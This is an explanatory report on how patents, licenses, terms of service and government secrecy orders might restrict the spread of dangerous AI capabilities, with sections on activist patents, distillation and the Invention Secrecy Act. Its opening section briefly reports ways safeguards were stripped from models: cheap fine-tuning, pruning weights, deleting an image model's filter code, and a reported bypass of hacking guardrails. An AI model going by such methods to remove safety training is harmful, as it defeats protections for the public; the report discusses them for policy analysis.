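# Using patents, licenses and contracts to restrict the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

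## How AI capabilities spread, and what a legal restriction must do to stop them

Patents, copyrights, trade secrets, licenses and contracts are tools of private law that let one party forbid another to use an invention, a text, a secret or a service, and ask a court to enforce the ban. AI companies use all of them, mostly for commercial reasons, but many also use them for safety. Their terms forbid customers to build weapons or malware with a model, and some developers attach similar conditions to models they give away. These restrictions are meant to help keep dangerous capabilities (those that could help someone cause grave harm, such as by building cyberattacks or biological weapons) from reaching people who would use them. US law matters most here because most of the developers and disputes are in the United States.

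### What there is to copy

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A program has to carry out the billions of arithmetic operations this takes, but Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that program without much trouble. So anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

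In training, the developer sets the weights to random numbers, then adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. For a language model, that data is mostly text from the internet and books. Training a leading model is slow and very expensive, but anyone who has the finished file can copy it for almost nothing.

Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. It can also undo the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning through OpenAI's own customization service produced a version of ChatGPT with no guardrails. Someone who has the weights may not even need to fine-tune. In another experiment they cite, researchers removed a model's guardrails by pruning three percent of its weights.

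An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever conditions the license sets. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). The developer of a hosted model can enforce safeguards by monitoring accounts, refusing requests and cutting users off. Once a model's weights are public, users control the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

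Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The distiller sends the stronger model many prompts and uses its answers as training data, without needing access to its weights. An early example is Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on answers from an OpenAI model.

### Property rights and contracts

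Henderson and Lemley begin their article by asking whether someone who supplies a thing they don't own can restrict how the recipient uses it. People tend to answer yes when they think of land or furniture, and no when they think of information. For example, a dictionary's publisher cannot tell readers how to use a word they looked up, because it does not own the word.

Behind the two answers are two kinds of legal claim. A property right binds everyone, including strangers who never dealt with the owner. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, a rule that lawyers call privity. The terms that matter for AI fall on both sides of this line:

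- A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, which the government grants in return for a public description of how the invention works.
- Copyright is the right to control the copying and adaptation of an original work, such as a book or a computer program.
- A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.
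- A license is permission from a rights holder to do what the right would otherwise forbid, often on conditions.
- Terms of service are the contract a user accepts in order to use a hosted model.

Trade secret law falls between property and contract in whom it binds. It applies to people who took the secret improperly, and to some who knowingly received it from them, but not to a rival who worked out the same thing independently.

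The reach of a license depends on whether the developer owns a right in what it licenses. If the developer holds a copyright in the weights, anyone who copies them outside the license infringes that copyright, even if they never agreed to the license. If the developer holds no such right, the license is at best a contract and binds only those who accepted it. Contracts about outputs have the same weakness. If a user promises not to train a competing model on a chatbot's answers and then posts the answers online, a third party who finds them there has promised nothing and, as Henderson and Lemley point out, can train on them freely. They call such terms a "mirage" because they doubt that AI companies own anything to license.

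### Five routes to new hands

A capability can spread without anyone copying a model when researchers publish a method and others use the paper to build their own version. The private tool against this is the patent, which can forbid people to use a method they are free to read about. The government can issue a secrecy order, which withholds a patent and forbids disclosure of the invention in the application. Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on research insights to be blunt, and they mention secrecy orders only for extreme cases, where wide distribution of an insight could cause severe harm.

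The second route is release, when a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights. The legal tool here is the license that comes with the download. The third route is theft or a leak, when somebody takes or passes on weights that the developer meant to keep private. Trade secret law is the natural response. If the thief broke into a computer system, so is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorized access to computers.

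The fourth way capabilities spread is distillation. Developers of hosted models try to block it with terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. These terms have not deterred everyone. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts against its Claude models.

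The last route is access to a hosted model. A customer can use the capability, even from another country, without obtaining any files or learning the methods behind it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Terms of service cover ordinary users, and negotiated contracts cover large customers such as governments. Developers depend least on courts on this route because they can also enforce restrictions technically. Anderljung and Hazell describe restrictions on uses, such as filters that block certain prompts or answers, and restrictions on users, such as checking new customers against lists of known scammers or sanctioned organizations.

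Capabilities can spread by a combination of routes, which weakens legal tools that look adequate for one route alone. For example, a customer with lawful access to a hosted model can distill it into a new model, then publish the new model's weights for anyone to download. The original developer has a contract claim against that customer, but perhaps none against the thousands of people who download the weights.

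### Four conditions, and a stolen car

A legal restriction keeps a capability from spreading only if it meets four conditions together:

1. There is a valid right to assert.
2. The right reaches the person who would do harm.
3. Someone able and willing to enforce it learns of the breach.
4. The remedy stops the spread instead of paying for it afterward.

The law of stolen cars meets all four fairly well. The owner has undisputed title to the car. That title binds the thief and generally anyone who buys the car from the thief, even though neither signed anything. The owner soon notices the theft and has good reason to call the police. If the police return the car, the thief can no longer use it.

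Suppose a stranger copies a file of model weights. Whether anyone owns a right in those numbers is an open question. If the developer relied on a contract, it may bind the first person who downloaded the file but not a friend who got the file from that person. The friend may also live in a country whose courts will not enforce an American judgment. Nothing is missing from the developer's servers, so the developer may never learn of the copy. If the developer sues and wins, the court can award damages or issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) that requires the defendant to delete the file, but every other copy will still work.

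For open-weight models, the third condition is hard to meet in practice even where the legal right is sound. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers who release weights, unlike those who host their models, often have no practical way to monitor or stop what people do with them. Even a rights holder who knows about misuse may not sue, because a lawsuit costs money and the misuse usually hurts someone else. A company has much less motive to sue a stranger who used its free model to write malware against somebody else than to sue a competitor who copied its product.

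People disagree most about the fourth condition. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* is pessimistic because nobody can recall weights after their release, and thousands of variants without safety features already circulate. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks a US ban could still limit use. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a ban can reach all of those companies. MacCarthy concedes that a banned model would survive underground, but expects ordinary businesses and users to mostly avoid it.

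Both can be right because they concern different things. Pushing a model off the main platforms reduces how many people use it. That helps a good deal when the harm grows with the number of users, as with fake sexual images of real people, but much less when one determined group with one copy could cause a catastrophe. MacCarthy is also arguing for a government ban, whereas a private company that wants a platform to take a model down must first have a right to assert, so the first condition still applies.

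### Why people turn to private law

Despite these difficulties, people look to licenses for safety partly because developers have offered them for that purpose. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comment on the risks of open-weight models. In its reply, which Henderson and Lemley quote, Meta cited the use policy of its Llama 2 model, which lists prohibited high-risk uses. In its report, the NTIA then considered, as one option, having a government body review and approve model licenses before developers release weights.

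California has gone further and written the idea into law, using private licenses to extend a public rule to later users of an AI system. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI to embed a hidden marker in the content their systems produce, so that others can trace it. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the company keep the marking function intact. The provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled this function.

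Most open-weight models carry no use restrictions. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026 and found an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) for only 106. About 61 percent had permissive licenses, like those common for free software, which let people use the model for any purpose. The four conditions are irrelevant to those models because the developer has forbidden nothing.

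The other reason is the lack of a public alternative. As of early December 2026, no federal statute specifically limits the release of model weights. Export-control law comes closest. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the export of weights for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. But the rule exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, and the Trump administration has declined to enforce it.

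The department has used the same body of law more aggressively against hosted models. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because researchers had found a way around the guardrails on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the order for one of the models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), doubts the order's legal basis. The department itself had treated remote access to software as something other than an export in three earlier advisory opinions. A customer has sued to overturn the order. The order took effect at once because Anthropic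 still controlled access to the models, which a developer can no longer do after publishing the weights.

The administration also runs a voluntary review of new frontier models (the most capable ones), but it has reportedly exempted open-weight models by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A mandatory regime would also raise the constitutional question of whether the First Amendment protects model weights as speech, which Vagle (2026) considers unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Private licenses largely avoid that problem because the amendment restrains the government, not companies.

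Developers generally need no federal permission to publish a model's weights, though Congress may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If that rule covered open-weight models, it would apply before release, the last point at which anyone can prevent their spread. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model in an emergency almost immediately, though most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law, so the only conditions on the use of published weights may be those the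 developer chooses to write.

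## Using patents to block a dangerous method

A patent on a method can apply before anyone builds a model, while licenses and terms of service apply to a model that already exists. The patent's owner can in principle stop everyone in the country from using the method to build anything. A few people who worry about AI have therefore suggested that safety-minded inventors patent dangerous methods and refuse to let anyone use them.

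### What a patent forbids and what it discloses

A patent application contains a description of the invention, followed by numbered sentences called claims. Only the claims are enforceable, and each one lists steps or parts. A rival infringes a claim by using all of them (or close equivalents) and can generally avoid infringing by leaving one out. A short claim covers more rivals than a long one, but it is more likely to describe something that already existed, which would make it invalid.

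As Duan explains in *Securing Patent Law*, an examiner checks that an invention is new and not obvious before the office grants a patent. A US patent's term ends 20 years after filing, so a longer examination leaves less time under patent. Patent law, unlike trade secret law, binds even people who worked out the same invention independently.

The public description must teach a skilled reader how to make and use the invention, and the Patent Office normally releases it 18 months after filing, often before deciding whether to grant anything. (Government secrecy orders are an exception.)

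A US patent also does not stop a company that operates entirely abroad from using the claimed technology, Duan notes. An inventor who wants protection in China or Japan has to apply there too. A US patent does keep others from patenting the same invention abroad, because it is no longer new, as Calvin and Leung (2020) point out in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

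### The argument for activist patents

The forum post *Patent Trolling to Save the World* argues most directly for using patents to block harmful technology. A patent troll is a firm that sells no products and makes its money by suing over patents. An activist troll would instead sue to keep a harmful technology off the market. In the post's example, billions of animals would have been better off if an animal lover had patented the battery cage and refused every farm a license for twenty years. Similarly, a researcher who found a technique that makes AI more dangerous could patent it and refuse to use or license it.

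An activist who patents a dangerous method to stop others from using it will succeed only if several conditions hold. The activist has to reach the method before anyone else publishes it. Others must have been about to find it anyway, because otherwise the activist has only made the danger arrive sooner. The patent has to survive a challenge in court, and its holder has to keep turning down money for it. Judges have to order infringers to stop using the method, not just to pay for it. Finally, there must be no other good way to get the same capability, and no other country where people can use the patented method.

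The post argues that most profitable inventions arrive within twenty years of becoming possible, so an early patent usually delays a technology more than it hastens it. That seems plausible for AI, where several labs often work on the same idea at once. But this competition also makes it hard for an activist to patent an idea first. The post accepts that activist inventors would have to be masters of their field and extremely altruistic, and suggests that a nonprofit could buy patents from inventors willing to sell at a discount.

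One commenter on the post proposed a cheaper approach, in which activists would file patents on various speculative ideas and sue anyone who later made one work. They would not have to do dangerous research themselves, because US law does not require a working prototype. But the application must still explain how to carry out everything the claims cover. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down claims to a whole class of antibodies because the patents described only 26 examples and readers would have had to find the rest by trial and error. A speculative patent broad enough to block a dangerous method would probably fail for the same reason, and developers could easily work around a narrower one.

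Another commenter thought the plan resembled gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The poster replied that the incentives differ, because somebody will eventually invent a profitable technology, whereas gain-of-function research would stop without grants.

Refusing to license is the easiest part of blocking a method with a patent, at least in the United States. In *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction for a company that had never used its own patented machine. Other countries give patent holders less freedom to do this. The post suggests using patents to keep polluting technologies out of India, but Indian law lets anyone apply for a compulsory license three years after the grant if the holder is not working the invention in India. An activist who used a patent to keep a technology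 out of the country would meet that condition.

### Which machine-learning methods are patentable

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics, and a machine-learning method is largely mathematics. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, courts ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an "inventive concept" that amounts to significantly more than the idea itself.

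In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive had patented using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. The court held that a patent is invalid if it only applies generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without improving the models. It did not decide how far inventors can protect new learning algorithms. Crouch (2025), in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas*, quotes Recentive's lawyer telling the judges that the company avoided claiming a new algorithm partly because the court might treat it as a claim to mathematics.

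The Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025 (docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, 2025). The Federal Circuit has ruled the same way since. In February 2026 it ruled against a company that had sued Amazon over a type of machine learning, according to Mealey's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026). In July it rejected patents on using a "deep learning device" to check how well a dental aligner fits. The patents required training the device on more than a thousand images of dental arches, but Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) explains that the court considered training on particular data a normal part of machine learning. The patents themselves listed well-known networks that could serve as the device. On November 16 the Supreme Court denied two more petitions challenging the Federal Circuit's approach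 to computer-related inventions (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) describes the Patent Office as friendlier to AI claims than it had been in years. In *Ex parte Desjardins*, decided in September 2025, a review panel at the office accepted claims to a method of training one model on a series of tasks so that it keeps what it learned from earlier ones. Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, a memo to the office's examiners, explains that the panel accepted the claims because the method improved how the model itself operates, with benefits such as lower storage needs and a simpler system. But the office's guidance binds examiners, not judges, so a court may still invalidate a patent when its holder tries to enforce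 it.

A patent claim on using an ordinary model to find software flaws or design pathogens looks a lot like the claims that failed in *Recentive*. General improvements to training or running models have the best chance of qualifying for a patent, but they serve both harmless and harmful uses, so an activist who blocks one makes all AI a bit worse or more expensive.

### A patent on faster attention

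The forum post offers an example of just this kind: FlashAttention, a way of speeding up the core operation of most language models. A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. Attention is the operation that works out, for each token, how much every other relevant token matters to it. From n tokens the model computes three tables of numbers, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), with d numbers in each row. The result is

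softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Here QKᵀ/√d is an n-by-n table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives weighted averages of the values. For 10,000 tokens the table has 100 million entries, and a chip spends much of its time moving them in and out of its large, slow memory.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the full table there. Suppose that an activist had discovered it first and filed a patent application in early 2022 with this claim:

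1. Load a block of queries, keys and values from slow memory into a small, fast memory.
2. Compute the attention scores for that block.
3. Update a running maximum, a running sum and a partial output for each row.
4. Repeat for the remaining blocks, without storing the full table of scores in slow memory.

This claim has a decent chance under the *Desjardins* guidance because the method makes the computer itself work better, though it is less clear whether it would survive in court. The claim would also have to be new. Researchers at Nvidia had published the running maximum and sum trick in 2018, and researchers at Google had described a block-by-block version of attention in late 2021, so the claim would have to be limited to the way data moves between the two memories.

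A competitor could still get around the patent by using Google's earlier version, which saves memory but gains little speed, by switching to an approximate form of attention, or by buying more chips. FlashAttention produces the same output as ordinary attention, apart from rounding, so a lab without it has the same capability at a higher cost. The post's aim is more modest than a ban. It suggests that slower models would be less profitable, so fewer people would work on them. That could cause some delay, but a well-funded lab would absorb the cost far more easily than a startup or a university.

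The patent would work best against companies that use the method openly in the United States. A firm that distributes a popular machine-learning library with the method built in, or a cloud provider that advertises it, is easy to find. A lab that runs private code in its own data center is harder to catch, because customers get the same outputs whichever kind of attention the model uses. A patent holder needs some factual basis for an accusation before a court will order a company to open its files, and it may have none without a leak, a published paper or a former employee who is willing to talk. The post concedes that secretive labs could probably get away with infringement.

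A lab in a country where the activist has no patent can use the method freely. US law forbids importing a product made abroad by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit limited that rule to physical goods and excluded information. A file of model weights probably counts as information. Anyone who ran the model in the United States with the patented form of attention would still infringe, but could avoid infringing by running it with ordinary attention.

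Meanwhile, the published application would explain the method to everyone. FlashAttention's inventors published it anyway, so a patent would have revealed little. Publication does much more harm when nobody else has found the method, or when one lab is keeping it secret. Foreign developers and people who ignore patents would learn the method, and only law-abiding American developers would be barred from using it.

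A commenter on the post raised another worry about disclosure. Technology companies traditionally protect themselves from patent suits by building up patents of their own, so activist suits might push AI labs to patent, and thereby publish, methods they now keep secret. This persuaded the poster to give up on the strategy for AI, but the poster may have conceded too much. A company's patents deter rivals who sell products, because the company can sue them back. An activist sells nothing and has no reason to fear a countersuit, as Calvin and Leung observe of ordinary patent trolls. The labs would do better to challenge the activist's patents as invalid. Patenting would still carry the danger of publishing the activist's own inventions.

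### What a court would order

Until 2006, an American patent holder who won at trial could nearly always get an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the Supreme Court ruled that judges must weigh four things before granting one: whether the holder has suffered irreparable harm, whether money would be an adequate remedy, which side an injunction would hurt more, and whether it would serve the public interest. The Court also cited the paper bag case in rejecting any blanket rule against granting injunctions to holders who do not use their patents.

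Christopher Seaman's 2016 study of rulings after *eBay* found that patent holders who competed with the infringer still won injunctions in the large majority of cases, while other holders generally did not. An activist makes no products and loses no sales to the infringer, so it falls into the second group. It can still argue that money is inadequate because it doesn't want to be paid, unlike most patent trolls, who want an injunction so that they can demand a higher price. But a judge would also have to decide that withholding the technology serves the public, even though no legislature has banned it. If the judge disagrees, the infringer will usually have to pay the activist a royalty but can keep using the technology.

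The post raises the concern that a research exemption would let universities ignore activist patents, but the United States has almost no such exemption. In the leading case, *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the physicist John Madey had run a laser laboratory at Duke, and the university kept using equipment covered by his patents after he left. The Federal Circuit held that the exemption protects only idle curiosity and similar purposes, and not work that furthers a university's ordinary business, such as teaching students and attracting grants, even if nobody makes a profit.

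Calvin and Leung note that European research exemptions are broader. Germany and the Unified Patent Court, which covers much of the European Union, exempt experiments on the subject matter of an invention. A European lab could therefore study how a patented training method works and try to improve it. Using the method as a tool to train a model for an unrelated purpose would be harder to defend.

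A patent cannot stop the US government from using a method. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the patent owner's only remedy is to claim compensation. The statute also covers contractors who use the invention for the government with its consent. Calvin and Leung cite a 2015 Federal Circuit decision, *Astornet v. BAE Systems*, and give the example of an inventor who objects to the government using a patent for surveillance, and who can make it pay a reasonable price but cannot make it stop. An American patent is therefore nearly useless against the American military for an activist who mainly fears military AI.

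Lawsuits are also expensive. The commenter who raised the problem of disclosure thought an activist troll would need hundreds of millions of dollars to change the labs' behavior, unless it got lucky with early cases. The poster thought philanthropists could provide the money.

### What biotechnology has tried

The post reports that a quick search turned up no inventor who had done this. But biotechnology has a close precedent. In 1997 Stuart Newman, a cell biologist, and Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against genetic engineering, applied for a US patent on creatures made by mixing human and animal embryo cells. They did not intend to make any. A patent would let them block such work until it expired, and a refusal would make it harder for anyone else to own such a creature.

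After about seven years the Patent Office rejected Newman and Rifkin's application, partly because some of the claimed creatures would be too close to human. Meanwhile, Congress had barred the office from spending money on patents for human organisms, and it made the ban permanent in 2011. Newman and Rifkin helped start a public debate and arguably made such work less profitable, but without a patent they had no right to stop anyone from doing it. In 2021 an international team reported growing monkey embryos that contained human cells.

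A less drastic approach is to license a patented method widely but forbid certain uses. The Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts, does this with its patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. When it licensed CRISPR to Monsanto in 2016 for use in crops, it ruled out sterile seeds that farmers would have to buy again every year, tobacco for smoking, and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Its licenses for human medicine exclude changes that a patient's children would inherit.

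These conditions bind companies that want a license, and a large seed or drug company can hardly do without one. They do much less to restrain someone who never asks for a license. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for practicing medicine illegally, and patents played no part. It is hard to tell how much the Broad's ethical conditions have prevented, because the Broad is not publicly known to have sued anyone for breaking them, and a licensee such as Monsanto may never have wanted to build a gene drive.

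Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped to propose CRISPR-based gene drives in 2014, wanted to use patent rights in them to make researchers disclose their plans before starting experiments. Patents are better suited to requiring disclosure than to imposing a ban, because researchers who agree to disclose their plans can go ahead and so have less reason to evade the patent or move abroad. As with the Broad's licenses, though, researchers in countries without the patent need no permission.

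### Patent pools and a "troll for good"

Calvin and Leung suggest something similar for AI using a patent pool, in which several companies license their patents to one another and offer them to outsiders as a package. Eight manufacturers did this for DVDs. An AI pool could admit only members who accept certain ethical standards, and could refuse licenses to makers of autonomous weapons, for example. A pool avoids some of the lone activist's problems because it would hold far more patents, making it harder for competitors to design around them all, and because its members sell products, which gives them a better claim to an injunction. But, as Calvin and Leung acknowledge, large companies that jointly refuse to deal with someone risk breaking antitrust law.

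There are many AI patents to pool, but the companies that build the leading models own few of them. According to the data firm IFI Claims, patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83 percent more than three years earlier, and received 209,518 applications. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* reports that Samsung filed 2,162 applications that year and Google 1,672, while OpenAI filed 35 and Anthropic eight. DeepSeek and xAI had no patents or applications. IFI Claims attributes part of the gap to a preference for trade secrets.

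Google has held a US patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, since 2019, but it has not used the patent to stop competitors from building such models. According to Calvin and Leung, Google told reporters that it holds its AI patents defensively, meaning that it wants them mainly to threaten anyone who sues it first. A patent pool also could no longer restrict much of the relevant software. For example, Google released its machine-learning library TensorFlow under the Apache license, which gives every user an irrevocable license to the contributors' patents in the code, whatever the user does with it. There is no publicly known lawsuit to keep an AI method out of use for safety reasons.

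In *Leveraging IP for AI governance*, a 2023 article in *Science*, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner propose a scheme that uses the enforcement tactics of patent trolls but does not depend on owning a dangerous method. Developers would share models and training data under copyleft terms, which require anyone who builds on the work to pass on the same conditions. These would be ethical conditions, such as labeling deepfakes or reporting cases of bias. Developers would give the power to enforce them to a single body, which would watch for violations and pursue offenders.

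Schmit and Wagner call this body a "troll for good" in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). It could fine offenders, warn about or recall harmful models, and reward whistleblowers. They leave open who would run it and where it would sit.

A body set up to enforce the terms would have a motive to sue, which a single developer usually lacks. But American courts will not hear a copyright suit from someone who holds only the right to sue, so developers would have to transfer ownership or an exclusive license to the body, which assumes they own a right in the model. A private body also cannot fine anyone who has not accepted its terms, and a recall does not delete existing copies.

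Schmit and Wagner expect that as more developers join, those who stay out will struggle without the shared models and data. This seemed more plausible in 2023 than it does now. Chae and colleagues found that most popular open-weight models now come with permissive licenses, so a developer who dislikes the conditions can build on one of those instead.

### Patents and distilled models

A patent might be more useful against distillation, where the holder is a company protecting its own product. Hulse, Newby and colleagues write in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, that patents may be a "silver bullet". They suggest claiming the process of generating outputs from a new and inventive teacher model and training a student model on those outputs. They would also claim the student model as the product of that process.

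Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, calls patents "a poor fit". Someone who distills a model does not copy its patented internal mechanisms, and the student model may have a completely different design. This is a good objection to relying on an ordinary patent on the teacher model. Hulse and colleagues partly answer it, because their patent claims would cover the act of distilling, whatever the student's design.

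Those claims have their own problems. Distillation in general has been public since at least 2015, so their novelty depends on the teacher being new, and a developer would need a new patent for each important model. US patents typically take about two years to issue, by which time the model may be out of date. Infringing a process patent also generally requires one party to carry out or control every step, and all the steps have to take place in the United States. In a typical case, the developer's own servers generate the outputs and the distiller trains the student in China.

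Claiming the student model as a product could avoid the problem of where the training took place, but courts judge whether a product is new by the product itself, not how it was made. The developer would have to show that the student differs from earlier models and prove which model it was distilled from. Hulse and colleagues hope that watermarks (hidden patterns in the teacher's outputs that survive in the student) will one day make that proof possible.

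If a developer got a valid patent claim to the student model, the claim would bind even people who never accepted the developer's terms of service, including an American cloud company that hosts the distilled model and a business that downloads it. The developer might also get an injunction. Hulse and colleagues cite a study in which about four out of five infringement verdicts between competitors led to permanent injunctions, and an AI company suing a rival is a competitor, unlike an activist. An injunction could push a distilled model off the main American platforms, but it would not affect copies abroad and would be hard to enforce against private copies. Sokhansanj notes that, as of July 2026, the leading labs had not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

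## Government secrecy orders on inventions

The Patent Office normally publishes patent applications, which is a serious drawback when the invention is dangerous. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. §§ 181–188) lets the US government block publication with a secrecy order, even if the inventor has never worked for the government or received its funding. Congress extended rules written for World War II into peacetime, as Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026).

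A secrecy order is meant to keep people from learning about a method at all. It cannot be combined with an activist's patent, because an inventor under a secrecy order has no patent to enforce.

### From application to order

The Patent Office screens new applications for sensitive subjects. Robert Stoll, a former commissioner for patents, said in a court declaration that only a few dozen of the office's 10,000 or so employees work on this (IPWatchdog, *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 2025). The office sends applications that look sensitive to the defense agencies, which include the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy.

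An agency then decides whether disclosure would harm national security. If the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the work, the agency need only find that disclosure "might" be "detrimental to the national security". For a private invention, it must conclude that disclosure "would" be detrimental. The Defense Department's 2010 directive on these reviews left "detrimental" undefined, which limits how much the stricter test protects private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that tracks government secrecy, says that "detrimental" is a lower bar than the "damage to national security" that officials must find before they classify information.

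Once an agency head reaches that opinion, the commissioner for patents must issue the order, as the Patent Office explained in the Federal Register (2025). The mildest type of order mainly restricts exports and lets the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business at home. The strictest types treat the application as classified or forbid all disclosure without permission. An examiner can still decide whether the invention qualifies for a patent, but the office will not grant or publish one while the order is in force.

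In peacetime an order lasts one year. The office must renew it whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the law sets no limit on renewals. Aftergood reports in *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High* (2014) that Gerald Ross applied for a patent on a way to defeat radio jamming in October 1977 and received it in June 2014, nearly 37 years later. An inventor who objects can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

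The Invention Secrecy Act also controls foreign filing, because inventors could otherwise avoid secrecy orders by filing first in another country. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to apply for a patent abroad, unless six months have passed since they filed in the United States and no secrecy order is in force. An inventor who files abroad without a required license can lose the American patent.

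A person who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The patent office can also declare the invention abandoned, which forfeits the patent and any claim against the government. These penalties do not apply to someone who makes the same invention independently and has never heard of the order.

The government owes compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use it makes of the invention. The inventor can claim it only after the patent office has found that the application would otherwise qualify for a patent. The claim goes first to the agency that asked for the order. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The inventor then has to prove what the invention would have earned without the order.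 Such a claim can go to trial even though the invention is secret. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court let a physicist who had found a way to hide objects from radar pursue his claim in a closed trial.

### How often the government uses the power

The Patent Office reports secrecy order totals each year. The recent figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. "John Doe" orders apply to private inventors whose work the government neither funded nor owns.

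| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders rose almost eightfold in four years, and the figures do not show why. The power is still rarely used. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so the 356 new orders in 2024 amount to roughly one for every 1,700 applications. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, requested two, after requesting none in the previous four years.

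Orders on private inventors have become less common. There were 49 in fiscal 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists, 43 in 2018, and no new ones in 2024. Most orders fall on government laboratories and contractors, where the government is in effect restricting its own work. Officials can usually keep a contractor's invention secret by other means, such as the contract, so the Act matters most for private inventors.

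No secrecy order on an AI method is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the orders are secret and the government has not released its current review criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when it published the 2018 figures. The criteria have gone beyond weapons before. Around 1970, agencies wanted to review solar cells more than 20 percent efficient. Some of the Navy's and Air Force's recent orders may well cover military uses of machine learning, such as recognizing targets. Outsiders usually learn of an order only when an agency lifts it and the patent appears, or when an inventor complains.

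### The cryptographers of 1978

Two inventors complained about secrecy orders in cryptography, a field where the NSA had long had a near monopoly in the United States. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for encrypting data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had applied for one on the Phasorphone, a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio voice calls. In April 1978, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on both applications at the NSA's request.

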